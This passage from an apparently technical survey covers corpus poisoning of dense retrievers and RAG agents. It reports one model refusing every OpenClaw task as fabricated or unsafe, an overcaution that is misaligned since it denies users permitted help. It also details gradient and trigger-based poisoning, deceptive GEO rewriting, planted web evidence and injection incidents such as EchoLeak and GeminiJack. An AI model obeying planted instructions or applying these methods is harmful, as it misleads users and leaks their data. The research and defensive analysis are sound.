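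The headline figures also come from passages that carry no message. To plant one, Zhong and colleagues started the passage with a fixed sentence, a conspiracy claim about the government, and optimised only the tokens after it. On Contriever, the attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The fixed sentence took up part of the passage and pulled its embedding away from the queries.

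### Better ways to choose the swap

The original loop picks a position at random, which wastes effort when that position offers no useful swap. Su and colleagues' approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD) instead spreads its candidates over every position. For a 30-token passage, it tests the five most promising tokens for each position, whereas HotFlip would test 150 tokens for a single position. If none helps, AGGD tests the next five for each position, so it doesn't repeat failed tests.

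Each AGGD step uses the same number of tests as a HotFlip step, and the gain depended on the retriever. With one passage on Natural Questions, AGGD raised success from 65.7% to 80.9% on ANCE, but only from 91.1% to 92.5% on Contriever and from 2.0% to 2.2% on DPR. When transferred to other collections, AGGD's passages sometimes did worse than HotFlip's. Testing randomly chosen swaps, without a gradient, reached 80.2% on Contriever, which again suggests that this encoder is unusually easy to attack.

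ANCE looks much more vulnerable here than the 1.0% in the table above suggests, but Su and colleagues searched a sample of 10,000 passages instead of millions. They also used shorter passages and fewer steps, which should have weakened the attack, so the smaller corpus probably explains why HotFlip did so much better. In a company's document collection, the number of passages an attack competes with may be closer to their 10,000 than to the full Wikipedia corpus.

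The reproduction by Li and colleagues cut the time to optimise one passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The original code calculated a gradient for each query in the batch, while theirs uses the queries' average embedding as a single target. The two targets are equivalent for dot products, as in the derivation of the best hub. The attack's success stayed about the same, although results with only one passage varied a lot between runs.

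Ben-Tov and Sharif found a more basic problem in the earlier work, which often fed the optimised tokens straight to the encoder. An attacker posts text, and the system splits that text into tokens again. If the optimised tokens include "car" followed by "pet" with no space between them, the system may read them back as the single token "carpet", which changes the score. When Ben-Tov and Sharif converted the passages to text first, those from the 2023 attack sometimes ranked lower than a plain copy of the question.

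Ben-Tov and Sharif's own program, GASLITE, discards any candidate that doesn't survive the conversion. It also averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the text to make the estimate more reliable, and swaps tokens at up to 20 positions before recalculating the gradient. Removing any one of these features reduced the attack's success by between 5% and 16%. With its standard settings, GASLITE needs up to 256,000 tests per passage, about half as many as the 2023 loop. Ben-Tov and Sharif still describe it as computationally demanding.

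### How much the attacker knows about the queries

GASLITE always carries a message. Each passage starts with a fixed statement from the attacker, such as an insult or a hostile review, followed by 100 optimised tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested it on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO with nine encoders and three levels of knowledge:

| What the attacker knows | Passages added | Result |
|---|---|---|
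| The exact query | 1 per query | First place for all 50 queries, on every encoder |
| The subject, with sample queries | 10 | Top ten for more than half of new queries on six of the nine encoders |
| A broad sample of queries on every subject | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of new queries on most encoders |

For a known query, optimising the ending almost cancels the effect of the unrelated statement before it. On MiniLM, filling the ending with copies of the query raised the average cosine from 0.016 to 0.618, and optimising the ending raised it to 0.974. But copying takes much less compute, and it was enough to reach the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the encoder.

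Optimisation matters more when the attacker knows only the subject of users' queries. In that case, copying sample queries mostly failed, except on Contriever, because each copy matches one wording and users phrase their queries differently. The ten optimised passages reached the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine encoders. A top-100 ranking is still useful to an attacker if a reranker reads that many candidates.

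More computing time would add little to these results. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared GASLITE with a hypothetical attack that could insert the ideal embedding without finding a text for it. With ten passages per subject, GASLITE achieved most of that attack's success. An attacker who wants to cover more queries would do better to add passages than to optimise each one further.

Two demonstrations tested the subject attack under less controlled conditions. In the first, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that answers from the user's documents. They added ten passages attacking Harry's character, with endings they had optimised earlier for web queries, and asked 20 new questions. Although the application split the files by its own rules, an adversarial passage was among the three it retrieved for 65% of the questions, and the answer was negative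 about Harry for 35%. Without the optimised endings, the same hostile text was retrieved for 5% of the questions and changed no answers.

In the second, the researchers advertised an imaginary phone that deletes its owner's photos. Many MS MARCO passages mention real phone brands, and the researchers added 200 passages promoting those brands. Ten optimised advertisements still reached the top ten for 76% of new questions about buying a phone, while ten plain copies of the same advertisement never did.

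For attackers with no sample queries, Li and colleagues clustered the passages in the corpus and aimed adversarial passages at the average of each cluster. On both versions of Contriever, this succeeded for over 80% of queries in two small collections. The adversarial passages made up 0.01% of each collection, or about one passage in the smaller and six in the larger. The attack had almost no effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer encoder.

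### Searching among embeddings

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, alter a passage's token vectors instead of swapping its tokens. An encoder produces these vectors, one for each token in its context, on the way to the passage's final embedding. They trained a second network to recover the text from the vectors, which it did with about 99% accuracy. They could then change the vectors smoothly, as an attacker changes the pixels of an image, and convert the result to text at the end.

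The method starts from a real document and trains a small network to alter its vectors so as to minimise

$$L = D - \min(C,\,5)$$

*D* is the average squared difference between the original vectors and the altered ones. *C* is larger when the recovered text has less in common with the original. Minimising *L* therefore keeps the embedding where it was while replacing the words, and the cap of 5 prevents the program from changing the words regardless of how far the embedding moves. The attacker needs no queries, because the new passage should rank wherever the original did. The aim is to clutter the results with useless text, and the method does not let the attacker include a message.

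Producing a passage took about two minutes, compared with an average of seven and a half for the faster version of HotFlip on the same hardware. Those times exclude preparing the separate text-recovery network that each encoder needs. The passages were also far more probable as language, with perplexity between 159 and 522 across six datasets, compared with 6,000 to 59,000 for HotFlip's.

The researchers describe the two methods as comparably effective, but theirs reached the top ten less often on all six datasets, for 32% to 50% of queries against 45% to 77% for the other. Their method compares better on their own measure of success, which requires only that the adversarial passage outrank the lowest-ranked relevant one. That is easy when a query has dozens of relevant passages, as some do in these datasets.

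### Encoders the attacker cannot inspect

Gibberish that works on one encoder usually fails on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, and no successes between different families of encoder. In the reproduction, Li and colleagues tested passages optimised against each of seven encoders on the other six, and the success rate was 0.0% for most combinations. A program that follows one encoder's gradient finds quirks that other encoders don't share.

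The passages made by altering vectors transferred better than HotFlip's on most datasets, but a much cruder method did best. It replaced 30% of a relevant document's tokens at random, and the result transferred because the remaining 70% was still relevant text. Ordinary meaning seems to transfer between encoders much better than optimised gibberish, which also helps explain why copied questions work on so many systems.

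An attacker who can obtain an encoder's embeddings but not its parameters can still test swaps without a gradient. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of search, did so with text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI encoder available only through a paid interface. It used a random search first developed to bypass chatbots' safety training, and it used GASLITE for the open encoder E5. Ten passages with malicious content had success rates of 72% to 76% on the two encoders, so keeping the parameters secret gave little protection.

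The search can work without words. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, started from 256 characters of repeated punctuation and replaced one character at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the similarity score. The program rejected any string that contained a word from the query. After 50,000 attempts per query, the strings scored higher on average than the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations of encoder and dataset. In 28 of the 35, the typical string ranked first in the corpus.

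Most of the exceptions came from ArguAna, whose queries are whole arguments of about 190 words. A string of 256 characters may be too short to match them. The corpora were also small, with at most 57,600 documents. Each string targeted one known query and carried no message. Gupta's test is more useful as evidence about what the score measures than as a practical attack. An encoder can place a punctuation string, which contains no information about insomnia, closer to a question about insomnia than it places a medical abstract on the subject.

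### Tests on recent encoders

Many of the best current encoders started out as large language models, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them safer. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested some of these encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding and ReasonIR. They resisted corpus poisoning better than older encoders, even when the attacker had their parameters, and larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust. Passages built for one encoder were again largely ineffective on others.

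*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that stronger encoders were no harder to attack. It attacked eight encoders with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Voyage, on a collection of financial questions. The amount of relevant text in the corpus mattered more than the encoder's strength, as it did for copied questions. The attack took 1.6 minutes for Contriever and 7.6 minutes for the smallest Qwen3 encoder on a single H100 graphics processor.

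The strength of the attack probably explains part of the disagreement, since an encoder that resists a weak search may still give way to a better one. The 2026 study by Li and colleagues used the kind of attack that Zhong and colleagues introduced, and later programs have outperformed it. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on the smallest Qwen3 encoder, its text reached the top ten for every known query, and the encoder was about as vulnerable to subject attacks as older encoders. Stella, with 1.5 billion parameters, held up slightly better. On the same Qwen3 encoder, Gupta's character strings beat the best relevant passage for 42% to 95% of queries, depending on the dataset.

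Ben-Tov and Sharif suggested making encoders more robust by training them to spread their embeddings more evenly in all directions. The 2026 study also tested this remedy and found no consistent gain in robustness, so crowded embeddings may be a sign of a vulnerable encoder without being the cause.

Keeping a separate vector for each token appears to help more. Against ColBERT, which does this, Zhong and colleagues got passages into the top 20 for 11.5% of queries using fifty 50-token passages, and for 20.1% when the passages were five times as long. With ColBERTv2, Gupta's strings scored below the best relevant passage on five of seven datasets. A passage has to match many parts of the query to score well with these models, so one token that happens to match well contributes less.

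### Score against fluency

The swap that raises the score most is seldom the word that belongs in the sentence. An attacker who wants readable text can subtract a penalty for improbable language and maximise

$$\text{similarity}(a) - \lambda\,\log \text{perplexity}(a)$$

The constant λ controls the penalty for awkward wording. In the earlier example, replacing "lamp" with "boat" raised the score by 0.18. Suppose it also raises the log-perplexity by 0.5. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, so the swap has a net gain of 0.08 and the program accepts it. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.2, so the swap has a net loss of 0.02 and the program keeps "lamp". A larger λ produces smoother text but rules out many swaps that would have improved the ranking.

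Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this penalty and two simpler constraints on E5. One constraint shortened the optimised ending from 100 tokens to 10, and the other limited the choice at each point to the 1% of tokens that the language model GPT-2 rated most probable. All three versions kept most of the original attack's success, and most of their passages evaded a perplexity filter that easily caught the original ones. The short ending may evade the filter because ten odd tokens barely change the average perplexity of a normal paragraph.

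Text can have low perplexity and still be meaningless. In one dataset, passages made by altering vectors overlapped in perplexity with genuine documents, but a language model judged that 94% to 99% of the passages failed to answer the query. Three human experts who checked a sample mostly agreed. A person reading the results would notice such a passage even if an automatic filter missed it.

An attacker who can guess the question therefore does better to copy it than to optimise text. Gradient search is worth the effort mainly when the attacker wants to cover a subject without knowing the exact questions, or needs to outrank strong competing passages and can study the encoder.

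### Passages that wait for a trigger

An attacker may want a passage to stay hidden until a query contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. A company could target questions that name its rival, for example, while the passage stays out of everyone else's results. Let **m**_T be the average embedding of queries with the trigger and **m**_O the average for other queries. The attacker can then look for a passage embedding **v** of length 1 that maximises the difference between the two average scores:

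$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{m}_T - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{m}_O = \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{m}_T-\mathbf{m}_O)$$

The best direction is **m**_T − **m**_O, which removes what the two groups of queries have in common. Suppose **m**_T is (0.6, 0.5), **m**_O is (0.6, 0), and a passage needs a score of 0.45 to reach the results. A passage aimed at **m**_T scores 0.78 with the trigger queries and 0.46 with the others, so it appears for both. A passage aimed at the difference scores lower with the trigger queries, at 0.50, but scores 0 with the others, so it appears only for queries with the trigger.

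This works best if the trigger moves the query's embedding a long way. A distinctive brand name probably does, but a common word such as "best" may hardly change the embedding, in which case the two averages almost coincide. Phantom (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to RAG systems, with a trigger that the attacker chooses. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, it uses the same HotFlip search as the 2023 attack.

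AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) optimises the trigger itself. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026) describes an attacker who puts false examples into an AI agent's long-term memory or document collection, and an optimised trigger that causes the agent to retrieve them while it works. This gives the attacker more control than relying on a word that users already type, because the program can search for a phrase that moves the query towards the planted examples. But few users would type such a phrase themselves. The attacker therefore needs both a way to write to the memory and a way to get the phrase into the query, for instance through a form or a web page whose text the agent copies into its search.

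## How language models and deployed services treat retrieved text

A retriever's errors would do little harm if the language model reading the passages reliably spotted them. The attacks on answers described so far mostly targeted models from 2024 or earlier, which usually answered from whatever passages they received. Newer models can run further searches and compare sources before answering. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested 13 recent models with planted web results in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026). The most resistant model never recommended the attacker's product, while the least resistant recommended it in nearly a third of cases.

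### Closeness to the question as evidence

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which passage a model favours when two disagree. They used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and collected web pages on each side through Google. They then gave a model one passage that answered yes and one that answered no, told it to use only those texts, and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model agreed with it. For example, a passage that meets six opponents in both possible orders takes part in 12 contests, and if the model agrees with it in nine, its win rate is 75%.

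For four of the five models, all except GPT-4, passages whose embeddings were closer to the question's had clearly higher win rates. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference.

Passages that address a question directly might also argue better, so Wan and colleagues tested the effect of relevance by editing the passages. Adding an opening line that named the question substantially raised the win rate, with the rest of the passage unchanged. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone mostly had no effect or lowered it. Copying the question into a passage may therefore help an attacker both by raising the passage's rank and by leading the model to give it more weight.

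Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little to judge by except the text itself. When nothing identifies the sources, it is sensible to choose a passage that answers the question directly. The result applies best to systems that pass only the text to the model. Newer models have long since replaced the five tested.

### Source labels and repetition

Later research told models who was making each claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

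Asking a model to assess how trustworthy the retrieved documents are before it rewrites its answers may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) ran a preliminary test of this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on questions about common misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. The test did not involve planted documents.

False evidence can also affect more than a model's factual answers. In an example from *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence made GPT-5 more inclined to accept a false claim and changed the advice it gave.

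### One false article among thousands

An agent that can search again may discover that no other source supports a claim. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using four generated webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The articles concerned invented companies, court cases and standards, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Agents could open any article and use their tools for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, the researchers added one false article about the question's subject at the top of the first search results.

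| Model | Correct answers, ordinary search | Correct answers, false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents rarely searched more in response to the conflict. GPT-5 used its tools an average of 6.6 times per question with the false article and 6.5 times without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly in ordinary searches and 93% with the false article, though this was a small sample from one of the four webs.

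The structure of the task may explain part of the drop. No genuine article contained a complete answer, so an agent had to combine several, while the false article contained specific claims on exactly the right subject. An agent that stops searching at the first answer that looks complete would often stop at the false article.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models rely on whatever ranks first. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the false article always ranked first. All the models tested came from OpenAI, and newer models have since surpassed them.

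### Planted evidence and planted instructions

Chen and colleagues varied the content and position of planted pages. They wrote 44 requests for help with health, finance, law and consumer technology, each of which a product or service could answer. They replaced one to three of ten real Google results with pages promoting a chosen product. They counted an attack as successful if another language model judged that the model's final answer recommended that product.

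| What the researchers planted | Average success, 13 models | Highest success for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent in one page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence in one page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary for an otherwise neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
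| An institutional page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The most successful attacks used text that looked like good evidence and contained no instructions. On Gemini-3-Flash, hidden instructions succeeded for one request out of 44, while false evidence hidden in the same parts of the page succeeded for eight. A model that resists almost all hidden instructions can therefore still rely on false evidence.

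Across all six attacks, the success rate was 31.4% on Gemini-3-Flash, 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two resistant models seem to have avoided the planted products in different ways. Claude flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, and Chen and colleagues suggest it relied on knowledge from training.

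When the planted pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still shifted noticeably towards the attacker's claim. Adding instructions to check and compare sources reduced the attacks' success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points on the three models tested, but didn't stop the attacks.

Moving the planted pages up or down the results made no significant difference on Gemini-3-Flash, the only model in that test. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shah and Ozgur's suspicion about top results, because rank may matter more when it affects what the model reads. Their agents saw only titles and short summaries until they chose an article to open, while Chen and colleagues usually supplied the page text with the results.

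The number of different sources mattered much more. When the planted pages seemed independent, the attack's success rate on Gemini-3-Flash rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page had little effect, which seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' findings on repetition. The two studies used different models, so repetition may work on only some models. An attacker who writes three different pages doesn't need to rely on it.

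All these figures assume that the planted pages are already in the results.

### Rewriting descriptions for a model that ranks

Online shops and AI assistants increasingly use language models to rank products as well as to answer questions. Sellers therefore have a reason to practise generative engine optimization (GEO), which means editing content so that AI services show or recommend it more often. An attack on an encoder only has to raise one passage's similarity to the query. In GEO, the ranking model often reads all the candidates together, so a product's description has to compare well with the others.

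Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested 15 GEO methods under one protocol. They used five datasets, mostly of product descriptions, in lists of seven to ten items. Each of the 729 items took a turn as the one to promote, and only its description changed. The ranking model read each list in ten random orders, and the researchers took the item's median position. If the item moves from position *r*₀ to *r*₁ in a list of *L* items, its rank gain is

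$$\frac{r_0-r_1}{L-1}$$

An item that climbs from eighth to fourth in a list of ten has a gain of 4/9, or 0.44. The researchers also had a language model judge whether each description contained text meant to influence a ranking system. They set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of unedited descriptions. The table gives results for nine variants with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranking model.

| Method | Rank gain | Items moved to first place | Edits flagged by the judge | Gain left after removing flagged edits |
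|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Add tokens optimised on the ranking model's parameters* | | | | |
| RAF | 0.026 | 6% | 55% | −0.002 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 |
| *Add text written by a language model* | | | | |
| Zero-Shot, one attempt | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.046 |
| TAP, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.074 |
| TAP, written by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.136 |
| *Rewrite the description in a set style* | | | | |
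| Content Improvement, all styles combined | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.108 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.020 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 74% | 0.021 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.078 |

TAP tests many additions on the ranking model and keeps refining the best ones. Its average gain was about 1.6 places in a list of ten. Its lead over Content Improvement, which never queries the ranking model, wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

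The methods with access to the ranking model's parameters did worst. They optimised their tokens with one set of instructions to the model, and the benchmark then ranked the items with another. RAF's average gain was low, but it had one success, a gain of 0.18 on the largest dataset. An attacker who knew the instructions used for ranking might do much better.

Perplexity detected only these optimised tokens. The judge caught most of the added quotations and statistics but flagged few descriptions with an authoritative tone. For Content Improvement and the authoritative tone, the edits it flagged tended to be ones that hadn't worked, so removing them hardly reduced the average gain. A list of promotional words caught 74% of the Content Improvement edits. Together, the two filters flagged 10% of unedited descriptions, and TAP still had a gain of 0.081 when Qwen wrote the text. None of the attackers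 had tried to evade the judge.

Broadly the same methods worked best on all four language models in the study, but the size of the gains varied. Content Improvement gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B and 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini. A conventional reranker, which scores each item separately against the query, gave quite different results. Adding quotations raised an item's position with every language model but lowered it with the reranker. A seller whose description must pass a reranker before reaching a language model therefore needs text that ranks well with both.

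### Why reported gains differ so much

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report far larger effects in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 stored lists of ten Amazon products and tried to promote the last product on each list. Without edits, the models largely kept Amazon's order, and the last product never reached the top five. With the most effective kind of added text, it ranked first in 80.3% of trials.

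Like TAP, their method repeatedly revised the text in response to the target model's rankings, but TAP moved only 24% of items to first place in the other study. The two studies used different models, products and starting positions. Jin and colleagues also used Amazon's list order, whereas Nimase and colleagues shuffled the list.

Such differences can affect the results more than the attack does. Nimase and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.25 when they scored StealthRank's texts with StealthRank's own program, but only 0.05 under the shared protocol. A larger gain in one study than in another therefore doesn't show that its method is stronger. Neither study tested a live shopping service.

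Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that methods also differ in how much they are allowed to edit. A method that can rewrite a whole page has an advantage over one that can only add a few words. This complicates the comparison in *GEO-BENCH* between full rewrites and optimised tokens, which are added at the end of a description. It can't fully explain the results, though, because TAP also only adds text and had the highest average gain.

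### Honest editing and deception

A seller who rewrites a confusing product description may increase sales and also help buyers. Wen and colleagues classify edits to text by which part they change, what they do to it and which cue they are meant to strengthen, such as relevance or authority. They note that clearer text can help users, while unsupported claims and false signs of authority can mislead them.

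Their classification suggests testing whether the edited text still makes the same claims with the same support. Moving the battery life to the top of a page passes if the figure is accurate and its conditions stay with it. Deleting the note that the figure applies only in power-saving mode fails, even though it makes the page shorter and easier to read. Making the tone more confident is harder to classify because it can easily turn "may reduce noise" into "reduces noise".

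By this test, one of Jin and colleagues' most effective methods is plainly deceptive. It has a language model write in the voice of an invented customer who has bought the product and compared it with others.

Nimase and colleagues call their rewriting methods "white-hat" only because the writer never sees the ranking model, although the term usually implies good intentions. A language model asked to add statistics to a short product description may have to invent them, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether they are true.

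Detection doesn't separate honest edits from dishonest ones either. The judge flagged 74% of edits that added statistics, and would presumably flag many where the statistics were accurate. It flagged only 10% of edits that adopted an authoritative tone, which can make a weak product sound better without adding evidence.

### Choosing tools and memories

An agent may have access to hundreds of tools, too many to describe in full for each task. Its designers can instead embed a short description of every tool and retrieve the tools whose descriptions are closest to the task. Developers usually write the descriptions of their own tools, so they could get a poor or hostile tool retrieved by filling its description with phrases from likely tasks. Copying likely questions into a passage gets it retrieved in much the same way. The consequences can be worse than a false answer, because the agent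 may run the tool.

The model still has to choose a tool from the shortlist. Chen and colleagues tested a similar choice by asking models to recommend skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. For ten tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they planted three search results recommending a skill they had made up. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. In a further test across three agent systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

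GPT-5.4-mini had almost never recommended a planted product in the main experiment. Knowledge from training may have protected it there, but it may have learned little in training about add-ons for a new assistant.

Claude was so cautious that, even without planted results, it gave no useful answer for any of the ten OpenClaw tasks. In eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. The tests were small, and because the invented skills reached the models through web results, they show how readily a model accepts a tool that others seem to recommend but don't measure how a hostile description performs in a similarity search.

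Microsoft warns that anyone who can inject instructions or false facts into an assistant's memory gains lasting influence over later conversations. If the assistant loads every saved memory each time, a planted one always reaches the model. If it retrieves only the memories most similar to the task, the attacker must also make the planted memory resemble the tasks they want to influence, or use an optimised trigger, as AgentPoison does.

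### False documents in company assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. *RAG Poisoning*, published by the security research group Zenity Labs in August 2024, describes an attack that needs only one planted document. As Habler and colleagues summarise it, the document made Copilot confidently answer questions with false facts the attacker had chosen. Zenity worried that people trust AI answers too much to check them.

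Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated a related attack, ConfusedPilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning*, an attacker with only basic access can add malicious content to documents that the assistant consults, and this content can change its answers.

Both attacks depend on retrieval. If a company states its travel policy or a supplier's bank details in only one or two places, a planted document may have to outrank only a few others.

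### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Other attacks on deployed assistants aimed to steal data. EchoLeak, which security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, began with an email to someone whose company used Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could extract sensitive company data without the recipient clicking anything. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the text of an incoming email could manipulate the assistant into accessing privileged data and sending it out.

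Habler and colleagues report that Noma Security's GeminiJack attack used one shared Google Doc with hidden instructions to make Google Gemini's search leak months of private emails and documents.

These attacks required the assistant to retrieve the hostile text, the model to follow its instructions, and the attacker to have a way to get the data out. Only retrieval involves ranking, and it could have worked correctly. An email about quarterly budgets is a reasonable result for a question about quarterly budgets, even if it also contains hostile instructions. The more serious failure was that the model treated a stranger's text as a command.

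The right fix depends on which step failed. A vendor can stop data theft by blocking the route the data leaves by, but the assistant can still retrieve a hostile email and repeat any false claims in it. Training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text also stops the theft, but the model can still repeat the wrong bank details from a document.

Chen and colleagues found that hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time, which suggests that recent models have become better at ignoring them. But those instructions were meant to promote products and weren't tailored to a particular service, so the result is weak evidence of how a mail assistant would handle an attacker determined to steal data.

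The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak, an attack in which a Copilot user clicks a crafted link that carries the attacker's instructions, and two conventional web flaws help extract the data. Better ranking would not prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't have to get a document into the search results.

### A planted web page about hot dogs

To test AI search, BBC journalist Thomas Germain put a joke page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he reports that people who asked ChatGPT and Google then got the answer that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. He says the trick took 20 minutes.

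The page made a false claim about the exact subject of the question, and the services repeated it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed almost no search interest in the subject, which made it easy to dominate.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study of questions about the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. The figure is second-hand, and such a post can be accurate. Germain argues more broadly that a conventional search engine shows people whose page they are reading, so they can allow for bias, while an AI answer may make the source less obvious.

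### When few sources cover the subject

A false answer doesn't prove that someone attacked the system. If the only page on an obscure subject contains an honest mistake, the answer will be wrong even if the retriever ranks the page correctly and the model summarises it faithfully. Models also make mistakes when they have plenty of sources. GPT-5 failed on 34.9% of Shah and Ozgur's questions before they added the false article, although their imaginary webs already contained some unreliable sites.

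The best way to tell the explanations apart is to run the same questions with and without the suspect page. Shah and Ozgur did this, so they can attribute the further drop of 46.9 percentage points to the false article. Outsiders can rarely remove a page from a live service, but they can record the service's answers before and after someone publishes the page. They can also check whether an answer repeats details that appear only on that page. The hot-dog claim is easy to trace because it names Germain, who had invented the ranking.

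In that case, Germain intended to deceive the services, and the lack of other pages made it easy. If an honest but mistaken fan page had given the same answer, there would have been no manipulation, but the retriever would still have had just as few pages to retrieve.

Even a popular subject can have few sources on a particular product. Chen and colleagues asked about subjects such as health and finance, and at least seven of the ten results on the page were genuine. But the planted pages promoted an unfamiliar product that the genuine pages had little reason to mention or criticise. Someone who checked only whether the subject had enough sources could miss that every page recommending the product came from the attacker.

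The two causes also call for different responses. If reliable sources are missing, the service can tell the user that it found only one page or decline to answer. If someone planted the page, the operator can remove it and look for others by the same author. Removal alone doesn't solve the problem on an obscure subject, because the next page someone posts about it will have just as few pages to compete with.

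## Ranking by more than similarity

Web search engines faced a similar problem with keyword stuffing in the 1990s. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords to its home page, often in text that visitors can't see. Search engines began to look for evidence outside the page owner's direct control, mainly links from other people's pages. Some defences for dense retrieval take the same approach, while others change the query or the retriever's training.

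### PageRank and TrustRank

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which introduced Google's original ranking method, warns that any ranking based on features that authors can replicate is open to manipulation. PageRank treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to. In a web of *N* pages, the score of page *u* is

$$R(u) = \frac{1-\beta}{N} + \beta\sum_{v \to u}\frac{R(v)}{L(v)}$$

The sum covers every page *v* that links to *u*, *L*(*v*) is the number of links on *v*, and β is typically 0.85. Every page gets the same small base score and passes most of its score to the pages it links to. A link raises a page's score most when it comes from a high-scoring page with few other links.

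But anyone who can make pages can also make links. Suppose a spammer creates 1,000 pages that each link only to the page they want to promote. No pages link to these 1,000, so each has only its starting share of 0.15/*N* and passes on 85% of it. Together they raise the promoted page's score to about 128/*N*, while the average page has about 1/*N*.

TrustRank gives the starting share only to pages that a human expert has checked, called seeds. The spammer's 1,000 pages start with no trust and have none to pass on. Trust weakens with each step away from a seed, and a page divides its trust among its links. Suppose two seeds each have a trust of 1, and one has two links and the other three. A page that both link to receives 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, before any reduction for distance.

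The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested it on 31 million websites and report that fewer than 200 good seed sites were enough to filter spam out of a significant fraction of the web. They also describe how spammers can get around it, either by posting links on unmoderated message boards or by publishing useful pages that attract links and hiding links to spam in them.

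An honest page also gets no trust if no chain of links leads to it from a seed. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison point out that the seeds may not cover every topic and that TrustRank favours larger communities. They propose calculating trust separately for each topic.

### AuthRank

Documents in a company's collection often don't link to one another. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, use a language model to infer links that nobody wrote. Their method, which an earlier version of the paper called RAGRank, is meant for reports about hackers and malware, which security teams collect from many public sources. It works as follows:

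1. Find pairs of documents whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.5.
2. Have a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how closely their claims and keywords match. If the newer document continues the older one's discussion, add a link from the newer to the older, with the rating as its weight.
3. Run PageRank on these links, with each document dividing its score in proportion to their weights.
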